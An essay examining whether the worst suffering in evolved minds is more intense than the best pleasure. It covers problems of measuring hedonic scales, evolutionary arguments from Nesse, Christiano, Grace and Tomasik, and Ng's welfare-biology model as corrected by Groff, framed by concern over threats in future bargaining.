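# Whether the worst suffering outweighs the best pleasure in evolved minds, and what this implies for threats

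## What it means to compare the worst suffering with the best pleasure

Peak asymmetry is the claim that the worst suffering a mind can have is more intense than its best pleasure. Many writers hold that this is true of humans and other animals, and they often begin with an imagined trade. Someone is offered five minutes of the best pleasure they have ever felt if they also go through five minutes of their worst suffering. They expect that few people would accept.

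Whether the claim is true, and of which minds, affects how much harm a threat could do. A threat is a commitment to do what another party considers bad unless that party makes a concession. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future in which groups with different values bargain over vast resources and some of them use threats. They argue that if bads outweigh goods, carrying out threats with even a small share of those resources could wipe out most of the future's value. Bads might outweigh goods for a moral reason, because suffering counts for more, or for an empirical one, because some bads take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. Peak asymmetry could be an empirical reason if it holds in the minds a threatener could create.

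### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who remarks that pain is stronger than pleasure may mean any of the following:

1. The worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. This is peak asymmetry.
2. Bad experiences happen more often than good ones.
3. Bad experiences last longer.
4. Bad experiences have more influence on attention, memory and choice.
5. Suffering matters more, morally, than pleasure of the same intensity.

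An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose one scale measures everything Vera feels, with zero for neutral feelings. In one year she has 100 unpleasant episodes of two hours each and 400 pleasant ones of one hour each. All have a strength of 10 except a kidney stone at −90 and an hour at her sister's wedding at +30.

Vera's worst moment is three times as intense as her best, and her bad episodes last twice as long as her good ones. But they happen a quarter as often, and when intensity is multiplied by hours, pleasure exceeds suffering by 4,020 units to 2,160. Effects on later behavior are a separate comparison. Vera has not eaten oysters since a bout of food poisoning, an ordinary bad episode at −10, while no dinner at +10 has changed how she lives. If a moralist counts each unit of suffering double, the year becomes bad on balance, 4,320 to 4,020, although nothing Vera felt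 has changed. If the kidney stone had reached only −30, there would be no peak asymmetry, but the moralist's total would still be negative, 4,080 to 4,020.

The five-minute trade holds duration and frequency equal, so a refusal does not bear on claims 2 and 3, but any of the other claims could explain it. A person might refuse because agony is more intense than bliss, because the thought of agony affects them more than the thought of bliss, because they expect nightmares afterwards, or because they judge that no pleasure, however strong, is worth that agony.

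### The scale and its zero

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Hedonic intensity is how strongly pleasant or unpleasant the experience is at a given moment, apart from how long it lasts, how often it occurs and how much it matters morally. A mind's hedonic range runs from the worst experience it can have to the best. The neutral point is the point within that range where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen (2012) gives the example of eating bread, where the first four slices are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and forcing down more after the seventh hurts.

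Any claim of peak asymmetry is partly a claim about where the neutral point lies. Vera's range runs from −90 to +30. Suppose she has put her zero in the wrong place, and the feelings she marks as −30 are actually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Her range then runs from −60 to +60, and the asymmetry disappears even though her experiences haven't changed.

The neutral point between pleasure and pain is hard to find. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, observe that people often feel the end of a pain as pleasant and the absence of pleasure as unpleasant, which suggests that the level people report as neutral shifts with what they have just experienced. Moen adds that it is unclear how an experience at zero differs from one that is not on the scale at all, such as, perhaps, the sight of a blue dot.

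### Whether pleasure and pain share a scale

All of this assumes that pleasure and pain are opposites on a single scale. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, point out that this assumption is open to doubt, though it can seem obvious. Pleasantness and unpleasantness might be two separate quantities, like height and weight. If so, it would make no more sense to say that someone's worst pain exceeds their best pleasure than to say that their height exceeds their weight.

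Moen defends the view that pleasure and pain lie on a single line. He starts with the difficulty that pleasures seem to have nothing in common. The philosopher Derek Parfit remarked that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy feel quite different. Grief, nausea and a burn also feel different from one another. If no shared quality makes these experiences pleasures or pains, there is nothing to measure.

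Some philosophers answer that a pleasure is any experience a person wants to continue and a pain is any experience a person wants to end, and they measure each by the strength of that wish. Moen thinks people want experiences because they are pleasant, not the other way around. People want pancakes because pancakes taste good, and a surprise can please someone who has had no time to want it. On Moen's reading, Jeremy Bentham instead split each experience into a sensation and a separate pleasure or pain, as if an inner gauge added up everything that reached the senses. But a person who jams a finger feels one thing, a pain in the finger. And a person who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at the same time, which a single gauge could not show.

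Moen's own view, dimensionalism, is that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who likened pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp are different sounds, but each has a volume, which is not an extra sound. Similarly, a taste or an ache has a hedonic tone. Two simultaneous experiences can have different tones, so dimensionalism allows that someone can enjoy chocolate while a pinch hurts.

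Placing pleasure and pain on a single hedonic dimension makes it meaningful to rank them all together. Peak asymmetry needs more than a ranking, because knowing that every pain lies below every pleasure does not settle which end of the range is further from the middle. The analogy with loudness does not help, because loudness has no negative side. Moen notes that the hedonic dimension, unlike most others, extends in both directions from zero. His argument is good against the claim that pleasures share nothing, but it does not provide a unit for comparing the two sides.

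On the sceptical view, happiness and suffering have no common unit. Knutsson (2016) argues in *Measuring happiness and suffering* that to say a population contains more happiness than suffering, we would need an additive ratio scale that covers everyone. Such a scale has a true zero. It would let us say that one person's joy is twice another's misery and add the two together, as we can with lengths. Knutsson does not believe that happiness and suffering have the structure for this. He cites economics textbooks that reject measurable utility altogether, but grants that philosophers are somewhat more hopeful.

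Peak asymmetry is a more modest claim than the ones Knutsson attacks. It compares two experiences of a single mind, without adding experiences together, and requires only that the worst lies further below neutral than the best lies above it. Saying how many times further would require ratios. But two of Knutsson's doubts still apply. Happiness and suffering may differ too much to fit on a common scale, just as nobody can sensibly say that a person has close friendships to five times the degree that others deceive them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka also imagines an objector who says that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good, and doesn't describe a separate psychological fact. Knutsson sympathises with this objector.

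If the objector is right, claim 1 on the list above reduces to claim 5. The objection also matters for moral theories. Knutsson (2016) argues in another essay that without one factual scale, it is not obvious what it means to give suffering more weight than happiness, or equal weight. But the objection looks too strong for small cases. Most people would say that the pain of a stubbed toe is stronger than the pleasure of a peppermint, and they seem to be describing the feelings, not just making a value judgment. It is much harder to tell a description from a value judgment when people compare agony with ecstasy, because hardly anyone has experienced the two close enough together to compare them.

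### Candidates for a common unit

The oldest proposal is to count steps in intensity. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), took the just perceivable increment of pleasure as the unit and treated all such increments as equal. He called their equality "a first principle incapable of proof". According to Knutsson, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö later refined the idea. If a person cannot tell state A from B, or B from C, but can tell A from C, then the differences too small to notice are real and should count as well. By this method, peak asymmetry would mean that there are more steps from neutral to agony than from neutral to ecstasy.

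Knutsson's main objection is that a person who perceives twice as many steps of displeasure as someone else need not suffer twice as much, because that person may just notice smaller differences. Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians can accept giving more weight to those with finer sensibility. The objection is still a problem for comparing the worst suffering with the best pleasure by counting steps. An animal might benefit from distinguishing degrees of injury very precisely without a similar need to distinguish degrees of delight, and its pains would then have more steps without being more intense.

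Extreme suffering is also hard to measure in practice. In 1940 the New York researchers Hardy, Wolff and Goodell introduced a dolorimeter, a device that warmed a spot of skin with a beam of light. According to *Objectifying “Pain” in the Modern Neurosciences*, they used it to find the pain threshold, the least intensity of pain that a person can perceive. No experimenter could ethically find out how many steps lie between that threshold and the pain of a man on fire, to use Knutsson's example.

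Pleasure and pain can also be compared through choices. Parfit proposed that a pleasure is greater than a pain when the nature of the two gives a person reason to have both rather than neither, as when a sublime view from a summit is worth the intense cold. This puts pleasure and pain on one scale, and it is the method behind the five-minute trade. But "greater" then becomes a matter of what there is reason to choose, as Parfit accepted. James Griffin, whom Knutsson follows here, suggested that in many situations a judgement about amounts of happiness and unhappiness cannot even be distinguished from a preference. Inferring intensity from choices therefore requires assuming that fear, memory and moral conviction have not influenced those choices.

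Laboratory measures can also mix the intensity of an experience with its influence on choice. *Functional brain reconfiguration during sustained pain* (2022) describes an experiment in which 48 people lay in a scanner with hot sauce on their tongues and rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future. The researchers chose this question because they were studying the motive to avoid pain. The ratings are therefore primarily evidence about how the experience influences choice, and its intensity can only be inferred from them.

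Direct ratings of feeling avoid that problem, but the same rating can stand for different intensities. In a lecture summarised in APS's *Measuring Magnitude*, the psychologist Linda Bartoshuk points out that a woman may call both her labour pains and her cup of tea "very strong", meaning strong for a pain and strong for a tea. Ratings also depend on the range of sensations each person knows. Bartoshuk asked ordinary tasters and "supertasters", who have more taste buds, to rate the sweetness of a cola, and both groups chose about the same point on the scale. When she asked them to match the sweetness to the loudness of a tone, the ordinary tasters chose 80 decibels and the supertasters chose 90, which is about twice as loud. In *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain*, she concludes that older methods fail to give valid comparisons between people or groups.

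Her finding implies that a questionnaire can't show which extreme is more intense if it defines 100 as the worst pain imaginable on one scale and the greatest pleasure imaginable on the other. Both extremes get the same number, however intense each one feels. Having people match both to the loudness of a tone would avoid this, but only if they match pains and pleasures to tones in the same way, and if some tolerable tone is loud enough to represent the worst pain.

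Lee and colleagues' brain-imaging study of pain and pleasure still relied on such reports. They gave 58 people capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and liquid chocolate, and had them rate their feelings continuously during the scans. Seven brain regions carried information about both the pain and the pleasure. From activity in those regions, the researchers trained one model to predict intensity, the size of a rating regardless of its sign, and another to predict valence, which includes the sign. The two models used largely separate patterns of activity within the same regions. In 62 new participants, their predictions had weak but real correlations with actual ratings, at 0.16 for intensity and 0.10 for valence.

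The capsaicin drew stronger ratings than the chocolate, so Lee and colleagues matched the two sets and converted each to ranks from 1 to 10. This treated the top rank of unpleasantness as equal to the top rank of pleasantness. That makes sense in a search for shared patterns, but it means that models trained on the ranks cannot show which of the two was more intense. Training on the raw ratings worked about as well, but the common unit then came from how participants used the scale. Knutsson argues that before any "hedonometer" (a hypothetical instrument for reading feelings off the brain) can measure anything, someone has to decide which brain process amounts to twice as much suffering as another amounts to happiness.

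### What each kind of evidence can reach

Most data on feelings come from ordinary days. The National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) defines experienced well-being, in its narrowest form, as the series of a person's momentary feelings through time. The usual way to record that series is experience sampling, which prompts people during the day to note how they feel. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* calls it the "gold standard" for measuring happiness. Experience sampling suits questions about how often feelings occur and how long they last, but it will seldom catch an extreme, because extremes are rare and a person in agony does not stop to answer a prompt. The most direct evidence about extremes comes from surveys of extreme experiences and questions about trades, which address them explicitly. Other evidence relies on extrapolation or theory.

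| Kind of evidence | What it could show | What stands between it and the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary arguments and models | Why natural selection might favour pains stronger than pleasures | Actual minds may not fit the model's assumptions |
| Experiments on good and bad events | Whether bad events have more influence on mood, attention and memory | Most of the events are mild, and influence is not intensity |
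| Loss aversion | Whether people give losses more weight than equal gains | A choice about money need not reflect a feeling, least of all an extreme one |
| Surveys of extreme experiences | How people rank and rate the worst and best they have known | Memory fades, and each person uses the scale differently |
| Exchange rates | How much pleasure people would require to accept a given suffering | Fear and moral judgement enter the answer along with intensity |
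| Brains and animal behaviour | Whether pain and pleasure use shared systems, and what animals will do to escape one or gain the other | Brain signals need calibration, and an animal's effort is a kind of choice |
| Experience sampling | How often good and bad feelings occur and how long they last | Extremes rarely coincide with a prompt |

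## Evolutionary arguments that pain should be stronger than pleasure

Most explanations of peak asymmetry begin with fitness, which is the number of offspring or gene copies an organism can be expected to contribute to later generations. A good meal makes an animal slightly more likely to leave descendants, while being eaten by a predator prevents it from having any more offspring. If feelings evolved to steer animals towards what helps them reproduce and away from what prevents it, we would expect the feelings that come with deadly injury to be much stronger than those that come with food or sex.

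People with opposite moral views use this argument. Some conclude from it that suffering outweighs happiness in the world. Others use it to question the intuition that suffering matters more than happiness, since evolution may have given people a skewed sample of what minds can feel. Magnus Vinding, who gives priority to reducing suffering, answers the second group in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He quotes a short version of the argument from Carl Shulman, who suggested that an orgasm may be less pleasant for humans than a deadly injury is painful, because death reduces reproductive success far more than one sex act increases it.

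### The fitness-loss argument

The argument's first premise is that a single event can destroy all of an animal's future reproduction, while no single event can add nearly as much. The second is that natural selection has made the strength of a feeling depend on how much fitness is at stake. Together they imply that the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures.

Suppose a female bird can expect to raise ten more chicks in her life. A good meal adds 0.02 to that number by making her slightly more likely to survive and breed, and a mating adds 0.5. A hawk wound that kills six birds in ten costs her six chicks on average. If every tenth of a chick corresponds to one unit of feeling, the meal feels like +0.2, the mating like +5 and the wound like −60, so her worst experience is twelve times as intense as her best.

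Most of that ratio comes from the number of successes still ahead of her. Her ten chicks will come from about twenty matings, so a wound certain to kill her would lose her the chicks from all twenty. An animal with fewer, larger successes should have a smaller asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Pacific salmon typically spawn in a single season and then die. For a salmon about to spawn, death would reduce its reproduction by roughly as much as spawning would increase it, so by this argument its worst pain and best pleasure, if it feels either, should be about equally strong.

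### Animals that win big

Some successes produce far more offspring than a single mating. Suppose an average male seal can expect to father two pups, and a male that wins control of a breeding beach can expect fifty. The average male would then gain 48 expected pups by winning and lose only two by dying. Males of many species risk their lives for prizes like this.

Vinding answers the objection by arguing that having so many offspring takes continual effort, with each mating adding only a little, whereas death happens once and is always a serious loss. The more prolific the animal, the more offspring a single death prevents. He grants that counterarguments limit how large the asymmetry is likely to be.

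Vinding's answer doesn't fully deal with the fight for the beach, which is also a single event. If death counts as one large loss because it rules out all later matings, victory should count as one large gain because it makes them possible. But arithmetic partly supports him. Expected future offspring can't fall below zero, so an animal can't gain more by winning than it would then lose by dying. The seal gains 48 pups by taking the beach and would lose 50 by dying the next morning. The largest possible loss is therefore at least as big as the largest possible gain, but for a big winner the two are nearly equal. Death also doesn't remove all of an animal's genes from later generations, because its relatives carry many of the same ones.

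### Whether feelings follow the stakes

The painfulness of different deaths is evidence against the idea that the intensity of a feeling matches how much is at stake for fitness. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, points out that burning to death feels much worse than freezing to death, and freezing much worse than a heart attack in the night, although all three reduce fitness by similar amounts. Nitrogen gas can kill people painlessly, which he thinks is because it rarely killed their ancestors. He thinks most pain responds to specific kinds of damage rather than to death itself. Fire does far more damage per second than cold, and if cold hurt as much, people would never have hunted in the snow.

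Some of the deadliest injuries may cause no pain. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (1991), in *What Good Is Feeling Bad?*, cites the biologist George Williams, who argued that damage to the heart or brain was so often fatal in nature that feeling pain there would have made no difference to survival. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, note that endorphins, the body's own painkillers, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an animal must act despite its injuries.

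These cases better fit the rule that a pain's strength should depend on how much harm the animal's response prevents, since selection favours pain because of what it makes the animal do. If resting lowers the wounded bird's risk of death from 60 to 50 per cent, then the pain that makes her rest is worth one chick, not six. On the scale used above, the wound would feel like −10 instead of −60, and her worst experience would be only twice as intense as her best. Pain can be more valuable than this if the animal survives and learns to avoid later injuries. Nesse's brother, for example, has worn a hat on every fishing trip since a fish hook went through his ear.

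Vinding raises a more basic doubt. Desires and felt needs may drive animals both to escape danger and to look for mates, and satisfying a desire may bring relief rather than a positive pleasure. The desire to avoid death might still be stronger than the desire for a mate. Vinding connects this with an Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the greatest pleasure. If that view is right, every mind that can suffer has a peak asymmetry, because the best it can reach is the neutral point. This asymmetry wouldn't depend on how much death reduces fitness. Moen's example of the pleasant surprise counts against this view, since at least some pleasures don't seem to be relief from a need.

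Threats may also have produced a greater variety of bad feelings than good ones. Nesse mentions a count in which negative emotions outnumber positive ones two to one. He explains that opportunities come in only a few kinds, while threats range from predators and disease to the loss of a mate, and each calls for its own response. This argument concerns variety, not intensity. A mind with ten kinds of mild discomfort and one kind of ecstasy would have an even more lopsided count, yet its best experience could be far more intense than its worst.

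### Good and bad relative to a default

Katja Grace questions how the fitness-loss argument counts gains and losses. An animal deciding whether to go near a snake might be bitten or might escape the bite. The fitness gained by escaping equals the fitness lost by being bitten, because both are the difference between the same two outcomes. Calling the bite terrible and the escape merely neutral means measuring both from some default, and the argument needs an explanation of why the default is where it is.

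Grace's best guess is that the default is roughly what an animal expects. Suppose the bird has a one in 1,000 chance each day of getting the wound that leaves her with six fewer chicks. On average, she loses 0.006 chicks a day. Compared with that average, a day without the wound is better by 0.006 chicks, and a day with it is worse by 5.994. A bad day is 999 times further from the default than a good day, but there are 999 good days for every bad one, so the total good and the total bad cancel out.

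Grace argues against the view that suffering should be expected to overwhelm happiness in total, and her model is a good reply to it. But the model still implies peak asymmetry, with the worst feeling stronger than the best, whenever disasters are rarer and larger than triumphs. If most days were slightly disappointing and one day in 1,000 brought an enormous success, it would imply that the best feeling is far stronger than the worst.

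Grace also points out gaps in her account. People's feelings don't seem to adjust much to their own expectations. Someone who has known about a dental appointment for months can still find it traumatic, so the default may reflect what was normal for our ancestors. People have since changed their surroundings mostly in ways they like, with less illness and hard labour, so joy may now outweigh suffering. She also wonders whether offspring that die almost immediately are part of the balance. If they aren't, they could suffer without any joy to make up for it.

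Tomasik's work shows why the default is hard to find from behaviour. For a simple learning agent with a fixed lifespan, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. An agent whose rewards run from −60 to +5 would behave just like one whose rewards run from 0 to +65. If selection acts only on behaviour, it cannot favour either agent, even though the first has a large peak asymmetry and the second's rewards never fall below zero.

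Animals may differ from such agents because of how their brains are built. Tomasik suggests that brains have separate systems for reward and punishment. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single system would have to fire steadily in ordinary moments to signal pain by slowing down. Two systems can both fire little most of the time, which saves energy if, as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng holds, producing feelings takes energy. The neutral point would then be the state an animal is in most often, which is close to Grace's guess. Pain would no longer be limited by how far firing can drop below a resting rate. Both pain and pleasure would instead be limited by how fast the cells can fire, so this design doesn't explain why pain should be stronger.

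### The smoke detector principle

Nesse's smoke detector principle mainly explains false alarms, though it is often cited in support of strong pains. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is a nuisance, but people can die if it stays silent during a fire. Panic, vomiting, cough and pain protect the body similarly. They usually do much less harm than they prevent, so a well-adjusted body will often produce them when nothing is wrong.

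Let C be the cost of a response such as running away, H the harm an animal suffers if it fails to respond to a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. Running costs C whether there is a danger or not. Staying put costs nothing if there is no danger and H if there is, which makes pH on average. If running gives complete protection, as Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, assumes, the animal does best by running whenever

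p > C / H.

Suppose a rabbit hears rustling in the grass. Running does her 1 unit of harm, and failing to run from a fox does her 100, so she should run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, about five of every 100 noises will be foxes. Running from all 100 noises does her 100 units of harm, while never running does her about 500. Running is still better when the chance is just above 1 per cent, even though there will be no fox about 99 times in 100.

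That proportion applies to noises that barely reach the threshold. Other noises that trigger a response are more likely to signal danger, so the overall share of false alarms is often lower. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates this share for cases in which signs of real danger tend to be stronger than harmless noise but overlap with it. When missing a danger is 1,000 times as harmful as responding, and half of all signs come from real dangers, about half of all responses are false alarms. When only a tenth of the signs come from real dangers, the share rises to 89 per cent.

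The formula doesn't determine how intense the rabbit's panic is. Any feeling would work as well if it made her run and did her no more harm. The principle therefore supports the claim that bad experiences are frequent, not the claim of peak asymmetry. The same reasoning applies to opportunities. If approaching a possible mate lowers a male's fitness by 1 and success raises it by 100, he does best by trying whenever his chance of success is above 1 per cent. Nesse cites work by Haselton and Buss that uses this reasoning to explain why men tend to read ambiguous signals from women as sexual interest.

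Nesse has a separate model for pain, which comes in degrees. In *What's Your Law?*, Nesse (2004) gives as his second law that a graded defence should increase until a further increase would do more harm than it prevents. Early increases usually help most. Even a little pain stops an animal from doing things that damage its tissues, and Nesse thinks pain that was twice as disabling probably wouldn't protect it twice as well.

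He illustrates the model with a defence that itself does 0.05 units of harm per unit of intensity. At intensity L, the harm that still gets through is 1/(L + 0.1). Total harm is lowest, at 0.44, when L is about 4.4. It rises to 0.75 if the defence is three units too weak, but only to 0.50 if it is three units too strong. Bodies cannot judge every injury exactly, so when too weak a defence is this much worse than too strong a one, selection should favour more pain than would be best with exact judgement.

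Medical evidence supports this argument about intensity. Nesse and Schulkin describe people born unable to feel pain. These people gradually damage their skin and joints, partly because they never feel the discomfort that makes others shift position, and they die early. Conditions involving too much pain are far more common. In the United States, 10 per cent of people report chronic severe back pain. Nesse and Schulkin think such conditions are more common because too much pain harms fitness less than too little.

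However, the model compares the pain of an injury with the ideal amount of pain for that injury, not with pleasure. A mind could have twice as much pain as it needs and still have pleasures stronger than that pain. The model also doesn't always predict excess. A very high fever can cause seizures, so too much fever may be more dangerous than too little, and Nesse expects selection to keep fever somewhat below the level that would otherwise be best.

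### Rewards that are too high

In *Hedonic asymmetries*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) compares pleasure and pain more directly. He imagines someone building an agent that learns from rewards, but mistakenly setting some rewards that don't match what the designer wants. If a harmless action brings too low a reward, the agent avoids it, and little is lost as long as other actions work just as well. If a useless action brings too high a reward, the agent repeats it. Even a rare mistake of this second kind can ruin the agent, because the agent will seek out the action that is rewarded too highly.

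An animal that can eat ten kinds of berry loses at most a tenth of its food if one kind tastes revolting by mistake, because it can still eat the other nine. But if one kind produces ecstasy by mistake, the animal may eat nothing else, lose interest in mates and fail to notice predators.

Christiano concludes that evolution selected against easy pleasure. Animals that found a way to trigger their own rewards without doing anything useful for survival or reproduction, and kept using it, left fewer descendants. Boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasures may have evolved as a result. The ability to switch off pain at will would be a similar shortcut, so selection should work against it too. But animals don't seek out extreme suffering, so there was little selection against it in situations they hardly ever encountered.

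Readers of Christiano's post questioned how general the difference is. Where there are many small rewards and only a few large ones, an agent that is too pessimistic may miss the large ones. Christiano's argument also requires that the avoided action isn't the only route to a good outcome, but for many animals nothing can replace mating. Nor can an animal avoid chronic pain the way it can avoid a bad-tasting berry. Nesse and Schulkin describe how repeated injury can lower the threshold for pain, which leads to more pain and lowers the threshold again. They suggest that this cycle may cause some chronic pain.

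Even where it holds, Christiano's argument better supports a limit on how easily an animal can reach or repeat a pleasure than a limit on how intense that pleasure can be. Boredom keeps an animal from delighting in the berry all day, but the first mouthful could still be as intense as any pain. Selection could also preserve an overwhelming pleasure that an animal gets only by achieving something rare and valuable, since repeating the achievement would improve its fitness. Christiano thinks evolution probably hasn't ruled out outcomes as good as the worst are bad. It only had to block the loopholes our ancestors could find, and he expects people to be better at finding new ones, which matters for minds that people might design.

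### Whether selection limits the intensity of pain

Pain can motivate an animal only up to a limit. If a burn already makes a fox abandon everything else to get away from a fire, a burn that felt twice as bad could not make it try any harder. The usefulness of pain can therefore explain its intensity only up to the point where the animal is trying as hard as it can.

One suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's post is that if strong pain and extreme pain lead to the same avoidance, selection favors neither. Extreme pain might even be safer, because individuals differ in how much pain they can tolerate, and extreme pain makes even the most tolerant animals respond.

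Severe pain can prevent action, which is a problem for this suggestion. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*, which classifies pain for research on animal welfare, describes "disabling" pain as pain that takes priority over most other behaviour and prevents most enjoyment. An animal in this state may stop responding to its surroundings. The next category up, "excruciating", covers extreme pain. Nesse and Schulkin quote Charles Darwin as writing that long-continued suffering "causes depression and lessens the power of action" but that pain is well suited to making a creature guard against sudden evils.

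Disabling pain might persist even though it is useless, because there may be no simple genetic change that caps the worst pains without also dulling milder ones. Selection also has little effect on such extreme pain, since a wild animal that loses a leg will probably die however much it hurts. Tomasik similarly argues that selection favored making burns excruciating but did not favor reducing the pain once they were bad enough to kill. People can also invent methods of torture much faster than evolution can adapt to them.

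Welfare Footprint researchers have recently argued that intense feelings, like any other trait, should evolve only when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. The benefits they list for intense pain include reliably overriding hunger, mating and the defence of territory when delay would be catastrophic, and perhaps helping an animal distinguish severe damage from minor damage. But intense pain also keeps the whole body in a state of alarm, which over long periods can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity. The researchers acknowledge that studies of prolonged distress don't directly measure the drawbacks of a brief extreme pain.

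They also distinguish the range of an animal's feelings from their resolution, which is how finely the animal can tell intensities apart. Suppose an animal's pains run from 0 to 10 and it needs to rank more dangers than before. Its range could stretch to 100, or it could learn to tell 9.1 from 9.2. Either change would let it put the most urgent danger first, but only the wider range requires more intense pain.

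This reasoning puts the researchers at odds with *Might intense agony be widespread*, which argues that there is "every evolutionary reason" for simple creatures to feel intense pain. According to the essay, mild discomfort would be unlikely to make animals protect themselves, while intense pain could produce fast, dramatic reactions. The essay also cites Dawkins's (2011) suggestion that simpler minds might need more pain to learn a lesson. Welfare Footprint's reply points out that reflexes can be fast and dramatic without any feeling, and that an animal that does feel pain could react strongly to weak pain if its threshold for responding were low. The reply treats intense pain in simple animals as a possibility to investigate rather than assume.

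In one of several replies to the cost-benefit work, a reader argued that the harm done by an extreme state hardly matters when an animal is about to die, so an alarm much stronger than necessary could persist, as the human chin has. The researchers accepted that this could happen if the extra intensity did no harm, but doubted that this is usually the case. The reader also noticed that false alarms are a problem for the suggestion. In the rabbit example, the problem could be serious. If a stronger alarm does an extra 0.1 of harm each time, 100 alarms do an extra 10. If only one of those alarms is caused by a real fox, the stronger alarm benefits the rabbit only if it improves her chance of escaping that fox by more than ten percentage points.

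The reader then imagined two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred. When starving, both feel enough pain to put finding food ahead of everything else, and they behave in exactly the same way, but Dolores's pain is much worse. The reader asked why Dolores's pain should use more energy or require a more complicated body. The researchers conceded that they have no general rule that more intense feelings require more of either. They claim only that some ways of producing very intense feelings may need to involve more of the brain or body. That is a considerable concession, because without such a link, natural selection cannot favor one intensity over another when both produce the same behavior.

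Another reader proposed that extreme pain is a by-product of the way nerves work. If cells send signals in proportion to damage, they will send an extreme signal when the damage is extreme, whether or not that is useful. Many animals that badly hurt die anyway, so there would be little selection against it. The researchers were sympathetic, but replied that fires, predators and severe injuries recur in every generation, so even a slightly better chance of survival can matter. A signal that grows with the damage may also be useful, since worse damage usually needs a faster response.

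A commenter on *Might intense agony be widespread* pointed out that an animal would make the same choices if all its good and bad feelings were multiplied by the same positive number, however small. Behaviour therefore cannot show whether a shrimp's feelings are as intense as a human's or a million times fainter, which is a problem for both sides. It is less of a problem for peak asymmetry, which compares two feelings in one mind, because multiplying both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

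How far that ratio should favour pain depends on what the pain is for. A pain that interrupts an activity only has to outweigh the pleasure of continuing. If the bird's best pleasure is +5, a pain of −6 is enough to make her fly off when a hawk strikes during mating. Deterring her from mating in the open takes a stronger pain. If mating there carries a 10 per cent risk of the wound and she weighs feelings by their probability, the wound must feel worse than −50 to keep her away. A wound that felt like −60 would do so, and staying away would also be better for her fitness, since she would give up half a chick to avoid an average loss of 0.6 chicks. But fear could also keep her away. A bird that felt afraid in open places, or acted as if hawks were more common than they are, would stay under cover even if the wound felt no worse than −6.

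## Mathematical models of suffering and enjoyment under natural selection

The fitness-loss argument is about how strong feelings benefit an animal. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) also considered their drawbacks, and used a mathematical model to conclude that wild animals suffer more in total than they enjoy. Ng and the economist Zach Groff later found a mistake in the proof. The corrected model doesn't settle whether total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, but it implies that for most species the best pleasure outweighs the worst suffering, which is the opposite of peak asymmetry.

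### Ng's model

Ng divides the members of a species into those that reproduce and those that fail to. Each success brings enjoyment of intensity E and each failure brings suffering of intensity S, with n failures for every success. In many species n is very large. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a spawning and an eastern oyster at least half a million, yet in a stable population each mother leaves, on average, only one daughter that lives to breed.

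The gap between the two outcomes, E + S, motivates an animal in this model. Feelings of +9 and −1 would therefore motivate it just as well as +5 and −5, as with Tomasik's learning agents. Ng shows that this holds even if the animal accounts for the probability of each outcome. Extra effort makes E more likely and S less likely by the same amount, so the benefit of trying harder depends only on their sum.

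Feelings of +10 for success and 0 for failure would motivate as well as +5 and −5, so failure would not need to hurt. Ng explains why it does by assuming that feelings use up resources, such as energy and the upkeep of tissue, that each further unit of intensity uses more than the last, and that suffering does not take much less to produce than enjoyment. If a feeling uses resources equal to the square of its intensity and there is one failure per success, rewarding success with +10 and leaving failure at 0 uses 100 units. Rewarding success with +5 and punishing failure with −5 uses 25 each, or 50 in total.

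When failures outnumber successes, equal intensities are no longer the cheapest option, because the cost of suffering arises n times for every success. Let C_E be the cost of one success's enjoyment and C_S the cost of one failure's suffering. Ng assumes that selection maximises E + S for a fixed total of C_E + nC_S. The solution satisfies

n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where E′ and S′ are the extra intensity that one more unit of cost would buy. If n is 2, the last unit that goes into each failure's suffering has to buy twice as much intensity as the last unit that goes into a success's enjoyment. Since returns diminish, this requires a lower cost per failure than per success, which makes S smaller than E. Ng had not expected this result. He called it a kind of "God-made" fairness between species, because animals that are more likely to fail suffer less when they do, relative to what they enjoy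 when they succeed.

He still thought the number of failures would more than make up for their milder suffering, so that nS would exceed E. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

### The error

Ng had inferred the last step from a graph, but Groff and Ng (2019) show in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that it does not follow. A higher n means more sufferers but less suffering for each, and diminishing returns alone do not determine which effect is larger. In their counterexample, intensity is cost raised to the power 3/4. Returns diminish, as Ng had assumed, but the solution is E = n³S. With two failures per success, E is eight times S, so total suffering is a quarter of total enjoyment.

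To find a condition that does work, they rearranged Ng's equation to n = S′/E′ and substituted this into nS > E. The result is

S × S′ > E × E′.

Each side is half the rate at which the square of intensity grows with cost. Because a failure costs less than a success, total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if that rate falls as costs rise, meaning that even the square of intensity has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng found no biological evidence on whether the rate falls. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Groff said that people have no clear intuition about this either.

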